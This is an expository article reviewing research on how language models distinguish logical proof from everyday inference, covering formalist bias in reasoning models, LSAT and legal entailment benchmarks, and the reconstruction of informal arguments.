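Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 29 later models whether they could infer one statement from others. On inferences whose validity is uncontroversial, the best model answering directly, Llama 3.1 405B, was right 89.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A chain of thought helped most models. For example, it raised Claude 3 Opus from 74.0% to 89.8%. But almost all the models accepted arguments such as "The keys might be upstairs and they might be downstairs, so they might be upstairs and downstairs at once."

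The models mostly did not treat "if" as the material conditional. They rejected inferences such as "if I strike this match, it will light, so if I soak it in water and strike it, it will light", which is valid on the material reading. Holliday and colleagues count this as correct, because nearly all philosophers and linguists who study conditionals reject the material reading of the English word. One of their reasons is the sentence "no student will fail if she studies hard". On the material reading, "if she studies hard, she will fail" is true of any student who doesn't study hard, so the original sentence could be true only if every student studied hard. It plainly doesn't mean that. The material reading still has defenders. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) argues that it captures "if" sentences that express general laws.

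### Ten patterns of inference

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of reasoning models in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*. They collected 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns, and labelled each pattern by whether it is valid in classical logic and by whether people accept it in everyday reasoning. They then asked seven models whether the conclusion "follows from" the premise, with yes, no and undetermined as the possible answers.

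Four of the seven models were reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, OLMo 3.1 32B Think, and a thinking version of Qwen3-30B. The other three were Llama 3.3 70B and the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of OLMo and Qwen3. All seven are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

The alignment rate is the percentage of answers that match the everyday label. The two labels differ for six of the patterns:

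| Argument | Valid in classical logic? | Everyday label | Alignment, reasoning models | Alignment, other models with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 isn't 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. | Yes | Reject | 1.3% | 40.0% |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie. | Yes | Reject | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake. | No | Accept | 36.3% | 80.0% |
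| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining. | No | Accept | 58.8% | 96.7% |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it. | No | Accept | 16.3% | 38.3% |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining. | No | Accept | 2.5% | 41.7% |

The reasoning models matched the labels every time on the other four patterns, where logic and everyday judgement agree. So their low rates in the table don't come from a general inability to follow short arguments.

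The two versions of Qwen3 started from the same base model, so their later training probably explains much of the difference between them. On the vacuous conditionals and Ross's paradox together, the thinking version matched the everyday label 2.5% of the time, while the ordinary version matched it 66.7% of the time with a chain of thought. For OLMo, the figures were 22.5% and 42.5%. But the models without reasoning training did not follow everyday judgement consistently either, matching the everyday label on only 3.3% of the Ross's paradox arguments when they answered directly.

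Ozeki and colleagues summarise the results in a measure called formalist bias, which uses only the 120 arguments where the two labels differ:

formalist bias = share of answers matching classical logic − share matching the everyday label.

The score runs from 1 for a model that always follows classical logic to −1 for one that always follows the everyday label. For example, gpt-oss-120b matched classical logic on 83.9% of these arguments and the everyday label on 8.9%, so its score is 0.839 − 0.089 = 0.750. The four reasoning models scored between 0.36 and 0.75, and the other models scored between −0.41 and −0.12 with a chain of thought.

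The negative scores are weaker evidence than they look. Of the 120 arguments, 80 have the everyday label "accept", so a model that answered yes to everything would score (40 − 80) / 120 = −0.33. Llama 3.3, which scored −0.41, accepted 93% of the arguments that people supposedly accept, but also 75% of those they supposedly reject. A habit of saying yes or no can't explain the reasoning models' scores, because they mostly said yes to arguments that are valid in classical logic and no to those that aren't.

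### Can instructions change the standard?

In a second experiment, Ozeki and colleagues told the models which standard to use. One prompt asked for everyday intuitive interpretation and what people would naturally infer. Another asked for strict formal logic and told the models to ignore conversational interpretations. These were the reasoning models' formalist bias scores:

| Model | No standard given | Everyday prompt | Formal prompt |
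|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.36 | −0.50 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.99 |

The formal prompt brought all four models close to the maximum of 1, but the everyday prompt brought none of them close to −1. Ozeki and colleagues conclude that it is much easier to make models follow formal logic than everyday judgement.

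That is true of the models' final scores, but the everyday prompt changed every reasoning model's score by more than the formal prompt did. Qwen3's, for instance, fell by 0.97 under the everyday prompt and rose by 0.55 under the formal one. The models started closer to the formal end of the scale, so their scores had less room to rise. Formal logic also gives a definite answer to each of these questions, whereas people may disagree about what they would naturally infer, so a model that imitated people perfectly might not reach −1.

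Another prompt told the models to decide whether formal and everyday reasoning differ in the given case, and to use the more appropriate one. OLMo's score fell to −0.48, but gpt-oss-20b's hardly changed, at 0.60. So at least some models don't reliably switch to everyday reasoning unless the user asks for it.

### Does thinking for longer make a model more literal?

Comparing two models can't isolate the effect of thinking, because their training differs too. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept each model's parameters fixed and changed only how much it thought. They gave the model a speaker's statement, such as "Some boys play", and asked whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all boys play".

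Qwen3-32B drew this conclusion 51 percentage points less often with thinking switched on. Of 40 open models, 30 became significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both. GPT-5 was about 20 points more literal about each word at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort.

Kou and colleagues also cut off the written reasoning at different points and made the model answer immediately. Qwen3-8B inferred "not all" from "some" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens, and 1% by the end of its reasoning. Part of this fall may reflect a growing tendency to answer "no", because thinking also made "no" more common when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer. But thinking made gpt-oss-20b more literal about "some" with either wording.

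The researchers also asked whether the sentence with "not all" must be true if the sentence with "some" is true. Here the literal answer is correct, and 21 of 24 models gave it more often for "some" or "or" after thinking. So thinking helps models avoid mistaking a suggestion for an entailment. But when the question is what the speaker believes, the same change can make them ignore good evidence. "Some boys play" doesn't prove that the speaker believes not all boys play, but it is usually a good reason to think so.

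Doubt about whether the speaker knows about all the boys doesn't seem to explain the models' answers, though it might keep a careful listener from inferring "not all." After thinking, Qwen3-32B's rate of inferring "not all" differed by only 4.2 points between scenarios where the speaker had checked every case and scenarios where the speaker had checked only some. Thinking also doesn't make models literal about everything. Qwen3-8B became 17.5 points better at understanding indirect answers, such as when someone is asked "Do you want a new challenge?" and replies that work has been boring.

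Results for the newest closed models are mixed. High reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 more literal about "or" but not about "some". Claude Opus 4.8 became less literal about "some" when asked about the speaker's beliefs. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking matched people at inferring "not all" from "some" in transcripts of real conversations. But models in general did little better than chance on less formulaic hints from the same source.

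It is also unclear how much of the literalness comes from reasoning training. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. In one question, Mary says that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50. Paul doesn't mow it. People tend to infer that he didn't get the money, though he could have earned it some other way. Some models followed the material conditional and did not make this inference, but being a reasoning model did not predict how well a model matched people. Kou and colleagues found that Tülu 3, which is not a reasoning model, became much more literal about "some" when its developers trained it on preferences between answers.

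### When is the literal answer a mistake?

Ozeki and colleagues took the everyday labels from discussions in logic, philosophy and linguistics, rather than asking ordinary people to judge the arguments. Gemini 3 Flash wrote most of the arguments, and experts in logic chose the best examples of each pattern. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how well the individual arguments match human judgement. Some labels are doubtful. For example, people who hear that it might be raining may well assume that it might not be, but still hesitate to say that the second "follows from" the first.

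"Follows from" can mean "must be true if the premise is" or "is what a listener would conclude". When the prompt doesn't specify which meaning applies, a model that refuses to infer "you may have cake" has correctly answered one reasonable version of the question. The formal prompt removed the ambiguity, and three of the four reasoning models then agreed with classical logic on at least 97% of the disputed arguments. The results with the everyday prompt are therefore better evidence of a weakness. With that prompt, the two gpt-oss models matched the everyday label only about half the time. None of the four reasoning models is among the strongest of late 2026, so newer ones may adapt better.

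A model can also match the everyday label for a poor reason. In one argument, the premise is that you ought to recycle a plastic bottle, and the conclusion is that you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home. The ordinary version of Qwen3 rejected this argument partly because burning plastic at home is harmful. Whether burning plastic is harmful is separate from whether the conclusion follows from the premise, so relying on it resembles the content effect.

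The vacuous conditional is an odd example of excessive strictness, because a model that accepts it is drawing a conclusion rather than demanding more evidence. The argument is valid in classical logic only if "if" is translated as the material conditional, which treats "if P, then Q" as "not P or Q". In one case, the thinking version of Qwen3 made that translation and then accepted the argument. Its proof is correct given the translation, but most experts think the translation is wrong.

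### Classical validity is not the same as good support

Treating "if" as the material conditional can make a claim look well supported when it isn't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Ana will take a certain drug, and half of the people who take it recover. Read as a material conditional, "if Ana takes the drug, she will recover" is false only if she takes the drug and doesn't recover. The probability of that is 10% × 50% = 5%, so the claim is 95% likely to be true, and it becomes certain if Ana decides not to take the drug. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs the probability that Ana will recover if she takes it, which is 50% in both cases. Holliday and colleagues use a similar argument about a coin toss to reject the material reading.

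A high conditional probability may not be enough to make an "if" sentence acceptable. "If Mark is wearing socks, his TV will be working" is probably true if the TV is reliable, but the socks are no reason to expect the TV to work. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) reports that conditional probability and relevance both affect how acceptable language models rate such sentences to be, though the size of these effects varies a lot between models.

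Ozeki and colleagues' ten patterns don't test how models judge strong evidence that falls short of proof. The arguments depend on the meanings of "if", "or", "may", "must" and "might", and none has a premise like "99 of 100 patients have the disease". A model could follow classical logic on all 200 arguments and still correctly judge from such a premise that any one of the patients probably has the disease.

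## What do legal tests show?

A model can reasonably read a prompt that asks only what "follows from" a premise as asking either what the premise proves or what a listener would conclude from it. Law exams usually specify the standard. On the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students, some questions ask what must be true if a passage is true, others what could be true, and others which statement the passage most strongly supports. The LSAT requires no legal knowledge, so ignorance of the law can't explain a wrong answer. Statutes and contracts add another standard, because many of their rules hold unless an exception applies.

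### One passage, four questions

All four standards apply to this invented passage:

> A library charges £10 for any laptop that comes back late, unless the borrower was ill on the day it was due. The library presumes that borrowers were well until they show otherwise. Last year, exactly 40 people returned laptops late, and 30 of them were ill on the due date. Omar was one of the 40. Nobody has yet asked him whether he was ill.

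| Question | An answer it accepts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true? | Somebody besides Omar returned a laptop late. | He was one of 40. |
| What could be true? | Omar was well on the due date. | Ten of the 40 were well. |
| What does the passage most strongly support about Omar's health? | Omar was ill on the due date. | Thirty of the 40 were ill. |
| What does the rule require, unless someone shows that the exception applies? | The library should charge Omar £10. | He was late and has not shown that he was ill. |

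Omar probably has a good excuse, but the library should still charge him, because it presumes he has no excuse unless he proves that he was ill. If he produces a doctor's note, the library has to drop the charge. Courts use presumptions in the same way, so what a rule requires can differ from what the evidence makes likely.

Each LSAT question has five choices and only one right answer, which makes it easier to answer without distinguishing what a passage proves from what it only supports. A model could estimate how likely each choice is to be true and pick the most likely one. This would work for "must be true" questions because only the right choice is certain, and for "could be true" questions because only the right choice is possible. For "all of these could be true except", the model would pick the least likely choice. It would never have to decide whether anything was proved, and would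 go wrong only if its estimates were too rough to separate, say, 99% from 100%. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can rank conclusions by how well a passage supports them, but weaker evidence that it knows which ones the passage proves.

The library's rule is different. A model that chose the likeliest answer would conclude that Omar owes nothing.

### "Must" and "could" in logic games

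Until August 2024, the LSAT had a section of puzzles known as logic games. *AR-LSAT* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) collected 2,046 questions from these puzzles. Of the questions set aside for testing, 26.4% asked what must be true or false and 26.8% asked what could be.

In one puzzle, seven directors, A to G, each serve on committee X or committee Y, under these rules:

- If A is on X, B is on Y.
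- If C is on X, D and E are on Y.
- F and G are on different committees.
- A and E are on different committees.
- If G is on X, so is B.

The question is what could be true if D and F are both on X, and the correct answer is that C and E are both on Y. G must be on Y because F is on X. C must also be on Y, because putting C on X would force D onto Y. That leaves three arrangements. In the first, A is on X, and B and E are on Y. In the other two, A is on Y and E is on X, with B on either committee. The correct answer is true only in the first arrangement, so a model that accepted only proved conclusions would reject it. If the question had been what must be true, "C is on Y" would have been a correct answer.

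Early models could hardly do these puzzles. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *From LSAT*, report that a model based on RoBERTa got 23.1% of the test questions right, where guessing would get 20%. The best system, which used hand-written rules to search for permitted arrangements, got 30.9%, and people got 59.7%. Malik (2024), in *Lost in the Logic*, tested newer models on 413 questions. GPT-4 did best, at 33.0% with a chain of thought, followed by Claude 2 at 25.7%. Malik found no noteworthy differences between types of question, including "must" and "could" questions, but a difference would be hard to detect in scores this close to chance.

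One of GPT-4's mistakes was to treat a possibility as a necessity. In the problem, a manager has to choose three of seven workers for a project, and exactly one of the three will lead it. Quinn and Ruiz can each join only as leader, so they can't both join. Smith can join only if Taylor does, and Wells can't join alongside Ruiz or Verma. The question was who must join if Taylor doesn't. GPT-4 answered that Wells must, because Wells rules out Ruiz and Verma. But the manager could choose Quinn, Verma and Xue without breaking any rule. The right answer is Xue. Smith can't join without Taylor, so if Xue didn't join either, the manager would have to choose Verma, Wells and either Quinn or Ruiz, and Verma and Wells can't work together.

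When Malik told GPT-4 that its answer was wrong and asked it to diagnose the error, it answered correctly on its second attempt. Counting second attempts, it got 70% right on a set of 43 questions. Part of this gain may come from the hint itself, since ruling out one answer leaves only four choices.

### A perfect LSAT score

Models have improved enormously since then. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the LSAT from April 2025, which has 77 questions, and on 1,037 questions from ten older tests. Neither set includes logic games. The questions are of two kinds, reading comprehension and logical reasoning, which involves judging short arguments. These are the percentages of logical reasoning questions that each model got right:

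| Model | April 2025 test (50 questions) | Older tests (633 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 46.0% | 57.0% |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly, the first perfect score by a language model on an officially released LSAT. DeepSeek-R1 also answered every question correctly with two other prompts. GPT-5 missed one question but would still earn the top score of 180. By comparison, GPT-4 scored 163 in 2023, and the median for students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174. The models could have seen the older questions in training, but not the April 2025 test, and the leading models did about equally well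 on both. Changing the prompt or the order of the choices made little difference to their scores.

Ku could switch off thinking in only two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Without thinking, GPT-5 fell from 99.1% to 95.3% on the older logical reasoning questions, making about 30 mistakes instead of 6, and Claude fell from 97.9% to 94.0%. In reading comprehension, GPT-5 lost 2.7 points and Claude only 0.2. These drops may understate how much written reasoning helps, since Ku's basic prompt didn't stop the models from writing out steps in their visible answers. But written reasoning isn't enough by itself. Ku's two smallest models, which had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, still got nearly half of the logical reasoning questions wrong.

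Ku gives separate results for logical reasoning and reading comprehension, but not for each form of question, such as "must", "could" and "most strongly supported". The totals still limit how badly a model can have done on any one form. If one form made up a tenth of the older logical reasoning questions, and all 6 of GPT-5's mistakes were on it, GPT-5 would still have got about 90% of those questions right. So when a question names the standard, the leading models seldom choose a wrong answer because they confused that standard with another. The test can't show which standard they would use if someone asked only whether an argument was good.

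### The right choice by the wrong standard

On one question from the April 2025 test, a model can misread the standard and still get the answer right. Some scholars believe that Massachusetts, in 1690, was the first government outside China to issue paper currency. A researcher replies that the government of New France paid its soldiers in playing cards in 1685. Test-takers must choose the assumption that would allow the researcher to draw the conclusion properly. The correct answer is that the cards were made of paper.

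This is a question about a sufficient assumption, which makes the argument valid when added to the premises. A necessary assumption must be true for the argument to work, but it may not be enough to make the argument valid. Suppose someone argues that Ana has measles because she has a rash. "Everyone with a rash has measles" is sufficient but not necessary, because Ana could have measles even if other people's rashes had other causes. "At least one person with a rash has measles" is necessary, since Ana would be such a person, but it doesn't make the argument valid.

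All six of the larger models chose the right answer. But DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which Ku reproduces, misclassifies the question as one about a necessary assumption, and so does the published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. Gemini also checked whether the argument would fail if the cards were not made of paper, which is a test for necessity. The mistake did not lead to a wrong answer because the assumption about paper is both necessary and sufficient. To find out whether the confusion affects models' answers, an examiner would have to offer a necessary assumption and a sufficient one as separate choices.

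In a pilot study, Ku also trained the 7B model as a process reward model, which scores written reasoning. The training used 209 questions with official explanations of why each choice is right or wrong. Reasoning could earn two points per choice, one for the right verdict and one for the right reason. The trained model then picked the best of five attempts at each question on the April 2025 test. Its picks were 63.6% accurate, compared with 51.9% for a single attempt and 55.8% for a majority vote among five.

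The method's whole advantage over voting came from logical reasoning questions, where it got 31 of 50 right and voting got 25. A difference of six questions is not much evidence. But grading a model's reason could in principle reveal that it chose the right answer by the wrong standard, which an ordinary exam mark can't show.

### Rules with exceptions

An LSAT passage contains everything the reader needs, but a lawyer applying a rule seldom has all the facts that might matter. Under US tax law, a widowed parent who keeps up a home for a dependent child counts as a "surviving spouse", and pays less tax, for two years after the year of the death. Suppose Ruth's husband died in 2023 and she keeps up a home for their young son. These facts support the conclusion that she is a surviving spouse for 2024, but they don't prove it, because she doesn't qualify if she remarried before the end of that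 year.

The wedding is a rebutting defeater because it is evidence that Ruth does not qualify. If the household bills in the file turned out to belong to a different Ruth, that would be an undercutting defeater, since the bills would no longer support her case but she might still qualify.

A lawyer can make the argument valid by writing the exception into the rule, so that any widowed parent who keeps up a home for a dependent child and has not remarried is a surviving spouse. The lawyer then needs the extra premise that Ruth has not remarried. The lawyer is no more certain of the conclusion than before, because the doubt is now about a premise instead of the inference. The list of exceptions may also be incomplete, since another section of the law may contain one or a court may recognise a new one. H. L. A. Hart raised this problem about contracts.

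Vague words also make legal conclusions uncertain. In 1958, Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but he asked whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. The argument "no vehicles may enter the park, this is a vehicle, so it may not enter" is valid, but for roller skates the premise "this is a vehicle" is a matter of judgement. Lawyers can use the purpose of the rule or earlier cases to support that premise, but not to prove it.

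Datasets that apply the entailment label to legal texts treat exceptions in different ways. SARA, a 2020 dataset on US tax law, pairs sections of the tax code with short descriptions of people's circumstances. A model has to decide whether a statement such as "Ruth is a surviving spouse for 2024" is an entailment or a contradiction. SARA also includes the statutes as a program in Prolog, a language that treats anything it can't derive as false. If the description doesn't mention a second wedding, such a program runs as if there wasn't one. Adding a sentence to the description could then turn an entailment into a contradiction, which can't happen with strict entailment. So SARA's label covers conclusions that hold by default, as in the library's rule.

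ContractNLI, which Yuta Koreeda and Christopher Manning released in 2021, uses confidentiality agreements. Its labels are entailment, contradiction and not mentioned. Suppose a contract states that a company must not show a design to anyone, except employees who need it for the project. These would be the right labels for three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The company may show the design to some employees. | Entailment |
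| The company may not show the design to anyone. | Contradiction |
| The company must return the design when the project ends. | Not mentioned |

Here the exception is in the text, so a reader can apply it without assuming anything about missing facts. The hard part is noticing it. A model that stopped reading at "anyone" would swap the top two labels. Koreeda and Manning found that exceptions like this helped make the task hard for models at the time.

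### What counts as entailment on a bar exam

COLIEE, a yearly competition in legal information processing, has used the word "entailment" for two different relations. In its statute task, a program receives articles of the Japanese Civil Code and a statement from the Japanese bar exam. According to *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026), it must decide, yes or no, whether the articles legally entail the statement.

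Article 5 of the code, for example, lets minors cancel most contracts they make without a parent's or guardian's consent. If the test states that a 16-year-old who bought a motorbike without consent can cancel the purchase, the answer should be yes. But Article 21 removes this right from minors who trick the seller into thinking they are adults, so the answer changes if the buyer used a forged identity card. An examiner who supplies only Article 5 and doesn't mention a forged card expects the candidate to assume there wasn't one. A candidate who insisted on strict entailment would answer no and lose the mark.

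The best result on this task in 2026 was 79 of 82 questions correct (96.3%). Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles*, achieved it by combining the votes of models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. The rules allowed only models released before 15 July 2025. A year earlier, the best method in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025) scored 82% on the 2023 questions and 86% on the 2024 questions. The questions differ from year to year, so this comparison is rough, but the improvement is probably real.

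In a harder version of the task, the program must also find the relevant articles among the 725 in the code. The winning team scored 95.1%. Alshehri and colleagues' best official entry, which used Qwen2.5-72B, scored 79.3%. It answered yes to 51 of the 82 statements, although only 41 were true. Alshehri and colleagues count 12 wrong yes answers and 2 wrong no answers, which is three fewer mistakes than a score of 79.3% would mean, but the bias towards yes is clear either way. When they later gave the same articles to their group of nine models, it answered yes to 42 statements, close to the right number. A newer single model, Qwen3-235B, raised accuracy to 91.5%. So the bias belonged to a particular model and prompt, and these results give no reason to think all models share it.

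COLIEE's other entailment task uses Canadian court cases. A program reads a short piece of a decision and has to find the paragraphs in an earlier case that entail it, though "entail" here is much closer to "strongly support" than to "prove". For example, a judge might rule that an immigration officer acted unreasonably by ignoring a doctor's letter, and a paragraph from an earlier case might state that officials must deal with important evidence that contradicts their findings. That paragraph is a good reason for the ruling, but the ruling doesn't strictly follow from it, because someone still has to judge whether the letter was important.

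Scores on this task are far lower. The winning entry in 2026 had an F1 of 0.490. Alshehri and colleagues scored 0.343 with a prompt that told their models to choose a single paragraph. After the competition, they changed only that instruction, to allow several paragraphs, and the score rose to 0.555. An average of 1.2 paragraphs counted as entailing each decision in their development cases, compared with 2.9 in the test cases. A program that chose one correct paragraph every time could have scored at most 0.508. Much of their low score therefore came from returning too few paragraphs rather than from failing to recognise which ones supported the decision.

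### Law school exams

The LSAT gives models the passage, and COLIEE gives them the articles or at least a code to search. Models also have to know the law to answer the questions in LEXam, which Fan, Ni and colleagues (*LEXAM*, 2025) built from 340 exams at the University of Zurich, most of them on Swiss law. The benchmark has 2,841 questions that require written answers and 4,696 multiple-choice questions.

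GPT-5 did best on the written questions, averaging 70.2 out of 100. Three language models marked each answer, and the lowest mark counted. To check the marking, Fan and colleagues asked three legal experts to mark 50 answers independently. On a scale from 0 to 10, the experts' marks differed by almost two points on average. Lawyers can therefore disagree about how good a legal argument is, even when they have the professor's model answer.

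Each multiple-choice question lists several legal statements and asks which are correct. The choices are combinations, such as "only the first and the third". With 16 choices, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4%, compared with about 6% for guessing. These scores are lower than the LSAT results, but a model has to judge every statement correctly to be sure of the right combination. If it judged each of four statements correctly 85% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right in 0.85⁴ ≈ 52% of questions.

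Fewer choices make the questions easier, because a model can eliminate some combinations without judging every statement. Fan and colleagues gave seven models the same 385 questions with different numbers of choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 68.6% with 4 choices to 35.6% with 32.

All the models did worse when a question asked which statements were incorrect than when it asked which were correct. The drop was especially large for reasoning models, and small models did no better than guessing on the negative questions. Models may overlook the negative word and pick the combination of correct statements. But the two kinds of question were about different statements, so the negative ones may also have been harder.

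Asking about the same statements in both forms would show how much the wording matters. An examiner could also ask which statements the facts neither prove nor disprove, since failing to prove that Ruth is a surviving spouse doesn't prove that she isn't.

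## Can models analyse and criticise ordinary arguments?

LSAT questions specify which standard to apply, but in everyday arguments, such as newspaper columns and research proposals, people seldom make clear whether they mean to prove a conclusion or only to support it. They also leave out premises that they expect readers to supply. A critic has to work out both the intended standard and the missing premises before judging the argument. Philosophers disagree about how to do this, and anyone who tests a model's criticism has to choose an approach, because the choice affects which answers count as correct.

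### Should a critic rebuild every argument as a proof?

Deductivists hold that the best way to analyse an argument is to treat it as an attempt at a valid one. If the stated premises don't entail the conclusion, the analyst adds unstated premises until they do, then asks whether all the premises are true. In *Reconstructive Deductivism and Its Misapplication*, Xie (2020) compares two versions of this view. Leo Groarke applies the method to every argument, while David Hitchcock applies it only when an argument is invalid as stated, isn't an obvious failure, and doesn't suit some looser standard, such as the one for reasoning from samples.

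Groarke can include every argument because adding the premise "if the stated premises are true, the conclusion is true" makes any argument valid, as with the "most" argument about Ana's rash. Groarke argues that people can hardly object to a critic adding this premise to their argument, since they are already committed to it.

The same kind of premise can also make terrible arguments valid. "The moon is full, so the footbridge is safe" becomes valid if the analyst adds "if the moon is full, the footbridge is safe", but anyone who rejected the original step will reject the added premise for the same reason. Two critics could therefore agree that the moon has nothing to do with the bridge and still disagree about whether the argument is valid, because only one of them added the premise. Hitchcock tries to prevent this by requiring that people can find evidence for or against an added premise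 independently of whether the conclusion is true.

Other philosophers think the project is mistaken. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin argued that people reason from evidence to conclusions using rules that often have exceptions. In his best-known example, a man born in Bermuda is presumably a British subject, unless both his parents were foreigners or he has become an American. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, the book became a key reference for people who wanted to study everyday arguments without formal logic.

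Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, catalogued more than sixty patterns of everyday inference, called argumentation schemes. Each scheme has a list of critical questions for testing arguments of that kind. On this view, many good arguments are presumptive, meaning it is reasonable to accept their conclusions until one of the questions gets a bad answer.

### An expert's opinion, analysed both ways

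Suppose someone argues that a footbridge is safe because Lund, a structural engineer, says so. The argument is invalid as stated, since engineers can be wrong. A deductivist could repair it in at least three ways:

| Added premise | Conclusion | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Everything a structural engineer says about a bridge is true. | The footbridge is safe. | The premise is false. |
| If Lund says the footbridge is safe, it is safe. | The footbridge is safe. | The premise only restates the step in question. |
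| If a structural engineer says a bridge is safe, it is probably safe. | The footbridge is probably safe. | The conclusion is weaker than the original one. |

Groarke favours the "probably" repair for uncertain arguments. But suppose the critic learns that Lund has seen only a photograph of the bridge, and no longer thinks it is probably safe. New information can't make a valid argument invalid, so the critic has to reject a premise. If the premise about engineers covers every case, Lund's case is an exception that makes it false. If the premise describes only the usual case, it is still true, but the argument was never valid. The deductivist could add "unless the engineer has seen only a photograph", but would then have to add another condition for the next exception.

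Xie objects that "probably" can either be part of the conclusion, as in "the footbridge is probably safe", or describe how strongly the premises support the conclusion. Groarke's analysis treats all uncertainty as part of what the premises and conclusion claim, so it leaves out the strength of the link between them.

Walton would leave the argument as it is and ask questions. Is Lund a genuine expert? Is the safety of footbridges part of Lund's field? Did Lund actually say this? Is Lund trustworthy? Do other engineers agree? What evidence is the opinion based on? The photograph is a bad answer to the last question, which makes it an undercutting defeater. Another engineer's report of a cracked beam would be a rebutting defeater. If every question gets a good answer, the critic accepts that the bridge is safe but admits that Lund might still be wrong.

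Both methods can reveal the same doubts, so the better choice may depend on the critic's purpose. Krabbe, in *Commentary on D. Godden's "Reconstruction and Representation"*, suggests that rebuilding an argument as a proof might help people find the issues they need to discuss, but might not suit someone who has to decide quickly. Godden (2005), in *Deductivism as an interpretative strategy*, holds that the method is justified only if the arguer is aiming at proof, or ought to be. A mathematician is more likely to meet that condition than someone deciding whether to cross a bridge. A reconstruction may also misrepresent the arguer, since, as *Is a Theory of Argument Possible* points out, it can be clear and convincing without being accurate.

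### Two opposite mistakes

A critic of the argument about Lund can mistake support for proof and report that Lund's opinion proves the bridge is safe. Someone who relied on that report might walk onto an unsafe bridge. A critic can also be too strict and call the argument fallacious just because engineers are sometimes wrong, a standard that would stop anyone who relied on it from ever learning from an expert.

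Some reasoning models have a formalist bias, which suggests they may be too strict, although the arguments used to find this bias didn't include any expert opinions. Most existing tests don't measure whether models can tell proof from support. A good test would need proofs, reasonable arguments that fall short of proof, and bad arguments, and would count each kind of mistake separately.

### Finding the parts of an argument

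In *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can work out which statements in a text support which others. They used seven collections of real arguments in which people had already marked the premises and conclusions. The sources included student essays, comments on debt-collection rules, medical abstracts, American presidential debates and a British political talk show. For each of 112,212 questions, they removed one or more parts of an argument, gave the model the surrounding text and asked it to choose the missing part from five options. The wrong options were other statements from the same text.

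The questions covered four argument structures. In a serial argument, one statement supports a second, which supports a third. In a linked argument, two premises support a conclusion only together, while in a convergent argument, each premise supports it independently. In a divergent argument, one premise supports several conclusions. A critic can defeat a linked argument by refuting one premise, but a convergent argument would still have the support of its other premise.

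GPT-4o generally did best. On serial arguments, it scored between about 49 and 65 out of 100 in six of the seven collections, and guessing would score about 20. In the seventh, a set of computer graphics papers, it scored 90. Gemechu and colleagues doubt that it understood those papers better. The papers contain an average of 324 marked statements, compared with 5 to 26 in the other texts, so randomly chosen wrong options were often about a different subject and easy to rule out.

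Scores were lower when the model had to find two parts at once. On questions about two independent premises for the same conclusion, GPT-4o scored 32 and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 42. Some smaller models scored close to zero on simpler questions, far below chance. Weak reasoning alone wouldn't explain this, so they may have had trouble giving answers in the required form. The newest of these models dates from early 2025, and current ones may do much better.

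The scores can't reveal either of the critic's mistakes. Gemechu and colleagues write the relation between premise and conclusion as ⊢, which logicians use for "proves", but they use it for every supporting link in the seven collections, however weak. A model that correctly matched Lund's testimony to the claim about the bridge would get full marks whether it treated the testimony as proof, as good evidence or as a fallacy.

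### Reconstructing moral arguments

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues tested twelve models on a related task in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (July 2026). The models had to recover either an argument's conclusion from its premises or its premises from its conclusion, usually with access to the original passage. The arguments came from encyclopedia articles on three theories of ethics. A language model, Qwen3.7-Max, had written out each argument's premises and conclusion, and an expert had discarded about a third of the results, including some whose premises didn't justify the conclusion.

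Another model marked each answer by comparing it with the reference version. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of the answer's claims that match the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's claims that the answer includes). The twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. All of them recovered premises better than conclusions.

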